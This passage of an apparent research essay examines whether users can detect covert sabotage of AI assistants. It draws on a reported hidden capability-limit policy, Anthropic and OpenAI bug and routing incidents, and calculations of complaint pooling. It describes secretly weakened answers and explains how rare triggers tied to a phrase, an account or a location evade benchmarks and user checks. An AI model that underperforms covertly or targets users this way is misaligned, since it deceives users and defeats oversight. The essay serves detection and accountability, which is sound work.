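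The developer Jonathon Ready found the policy in the system card and drew attention to it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the reaction was so hostile that within about a day of the release Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now says that users can see when they are switched to an older model.

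Critics called the original policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic saw it as a safeguard against speeding up other AI developers, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. For a user who received a weakened answer, though, the change was deliberate, hidden and harmful to their work. It differed from ordinary covert sabotage mainly because the company had published the policy.

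The policy was in force too briefly to show whether users could have discovered it from the answers alone. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the original passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers, while nearly everyone else would have seen nothing wrong. People at the affected organizations might have sensed a pattern, but they might also have concluded that Fable was weak at this kind of work, which is difficult for any model.

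Anthropic later said it had chosen a hidden restriction partly because users can probe a visible one (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A user who sees a refusal can reword the request until it goes through, but one who gets a mediocre answer doesn't know there is anything to get around. Anthropic added that hidden restrictions can target requests more narrowly, and both properties would be useful to a saboteur.

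Disclosure created a different problem, because users who know that an assistant may secretly hold back have a reason to suspect any poor answer, even when the assistant did not hold back. Ready had built a small travel app with its own ranking model and worried that this might count as forbidden work.

### Bugs as natural experiments

Bugs can provide better evidence about timing than sabotage does, because the company can use its records to find when each bug began. Anthropic has published two such accounts. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and related products.

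| Fault | What users might see | Began | Days until main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers | August 5, 2025 | 30 |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | August 25, 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler bug | Worse choices of words | August 25, 2025 | About 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | A less intelligent assistant | March 4, 2026 | 34 |
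| Software kept deleting earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | March 26, 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | Slightly worse code | April 16, 2026 | 4 |

The server fault shows how much a fault's rarity affects whether users notice it. For its first 24 days, it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, an unrelated change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Complaints spiked, and Anthropic fixed the fault six days later. Two other bugs had appeared in the meantime, so the higher share can't fully explain the complaints.

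Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the complaints it usually receives. Many of them may well have been unrelated to the fault, given how few requests it affected. Later, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them noticed.

The company's own tests missed the decline at first, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which also makes such mistakes harder for users to see. One bug was so inconsistent that the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. A user who repeated a question to check a bad answer might get a good one and stop looking into it, much as they might with a backdoor.

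In 2026, users again complained before Anthropic could reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic says the feedback and reproducible examples that users shared allowed it to find and fix the faults.

Users succeeded here, but two of the three changes are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic had announced the reduction in reasoning in a message inside the product, so people who then found Claude Code less intelligent already had a reason to expect it.

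The instruction to write less, however, was probably too subtle for any one user to identify. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 90% to 87% accuracy, a user would have had to check about 670 answers in the four days the instruction was in place to detect it by the earlier method.

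The reasoning bug gave users better clues. The agent forgot why it had made its edits, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage limits faster than normal. Someone who can't judge code can still notice reaching a usage limit sooner than usual. A saboteur would have to avoid side effects like these as well as obvious mistakes in the answers.

### Right about the decline, wrong about the reason

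Participants in the laptop study assumed that bad advice was an innocent mistake, but people who complain online about a product they pay for are much quicker to suspect the company. During the 2025 bugs, some accused Anthropic of deliberately making Claude worse to save money. The company denied this in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) and blamed unrelated bugs. If that is true, these users correctly noticed a change but misjudged its cause. The denial comes from the company itself, though its detailed technical account makes it more believable.

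Users who suspect the company are sometimes right. In September 2025, ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI was secretly moving them to other models. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the company was testing a system that sent individual messages to a stricter model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI presented the system as a safety measure. According to The Decoder, the switch became obvious only if users asked which model was answering. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying users' anger at losing the model they had chosen.

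One programmer confirmed a similar suspicion. In February 2026, the programmer was using GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, when the service suddenly became slower and felt different. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2? (2026)*, the programmer's post on the forum Hacker News, describes turning on detailed logs and finding that GPT-5.2 had answered instead.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives the likely reason. The company was sending requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the older model, sometimes by mistake, and had not yet added notices to all its products. The programmer identified the change on the day it happened, but started looking partly because of the model's speed and confirmed the change in a log that most users would never open. If a saboteur altered the model without renaming it, the log would not show the change.

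Other complaints may have had little to do with the model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of claims that Codex, its coding agent, had become worse. The investigation found smaller problems and changes in how people used the agent, but no single large fault. For example, more sessions were using compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session. People who began having longer conversations could therefore get worse results from the same model.

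This was at most a partial false alarm, since OpenAI did find things to fix. A complete false alarm is hard to prove, because a company can rule out only the faults it thinks to look for. Users can also become disappointed with an assistant that hasn't changed, perhaps because the novelty wears off or early successes lead them to try harder tasks.

Complaints on OpenAI's forum look much the same whatever the cause. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user suspects the company of restricting the model's reasoning to push people toward newer models. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, another wonders whether OpenAI has shortened the reasoning to reduce server load, but admits that this is speculation. Neither user offers measurements. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone replied to similar complaints by saying that OpenAI had recently fixed the issue.

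Such complaints are also constant. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected a week of them from Reddit in late August 2026, covering Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude. The site exists to document AI's drawbacks, so its selection can't show how common these complaints are. But if some users are always complaining, complaints during real sabotage would be weak evidence that users had detected it.

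### What many users can do together

A single user who gets a bad answer usually can't tell whether the assistant itself is bad. A large group can do better. People can ask the same assistant the same question and compare the answers. They can also pool complaints, so that a problem each person meets once a month shows up many times a day. Technically skilled users can run a fixed set of tests every day and publish the scores, which gives everyone else the baseline they lack.

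A rough calculation shows how pooling complaints helps. Suppose users check 100,000 answers a day and complain about 1% of them even when the assistant is honest. That makes about 1,000 complaints a day, and the total would typically vary by about 30 by chance. Now suppose a saboteur corrupts 1% of the answers, and users spot a tenth of the corrupted ones. That adds 100 complaints a day, more than three times the usual variation, which anyone keeping count would notice.

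Real complaints are harder to interpret because they rise when people learn from a news story or popular post what to look for, and a new release can change what people expect. The company also sees far more complaints than any user does. Pooling complaints therefore works best when someone turns one into an example that other people can reproduce, such as the ones that helped Anthropic.

Suppose instead that the saboteur targets ten people, each of whom checks ten answers a day, and corrupts every answer they receive. If they too spot a tenth of the bad answers, they add only ten complaints to the daily thousand, and nobody would notice the difference in the total.

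Comparing answers with other users also fails, because everyone outside the target group gets honest ones. A victim who posts a bad answer will hear that the assistant works fine for others, and may blame their own wording. Something similar happened by accident in 2025, when Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same faulty server. Some users had repeated trouble while others had none, so the company received contradictory reports.

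A rare trigger makes sabotage hard to catch with repeated tests, as it does with spot checks. A daily benchmark can run for years without including the trigger, and its scores will stay normal. If the trigger is a phrase, someone could expose the sabotage by posting the full conversation for others to copy. But people often shorten or reword their examples, partly to protect their privacy, and may remove the phrase. If the trigger is the user's account or location, even an exact copy will produce an honest answer for users with a different account or location.

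Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the Fable case makes this a practical concern. A company that can weaken answers about AI development could use the same methods to make a model less honest with one demographic group, political party or person, and switch the change on and off quickly. Governments could pressure companies to make such changes. Forethought concludes that these would be very hard for outsiders to discover. It recommends that companies pledge not to make them, so that an employee who found one would have grounds to blow the whistle. Employees can see the instruction itself, which users can only try to infer from the answers.

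### The cases nobody hears about

These incidents can't show how often users detect sabotage, because undetected sabotage never becomes a known incident. Ten known cases could be all that occurred or ten out of a thousand.

The known cases also overrepresent sabotage that is easy to find. Grok's answers were bizarre, Amazon's extension contained instructions that researchers could read, and Anthropic published its policy on Fable. None of the three came to light because an ordinary user noticed that plausible answers had become slightly worse. We would expect this if users can't detect subtle sabotage, but also if subtle sabotage is rare.

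Published accounts of bugs have a similar selection problem, since a company has little reason to write about a bug that nobody complained about. The delays in the table may therefore be shorter than for bugs in general. They may also be shorter than for sabotage, because nobody designed these bugs to escape notice, and Anthropic wanted to find them. If a company sabotaged its own assistant, users' complaints would go to the company responsible for the sabotage.
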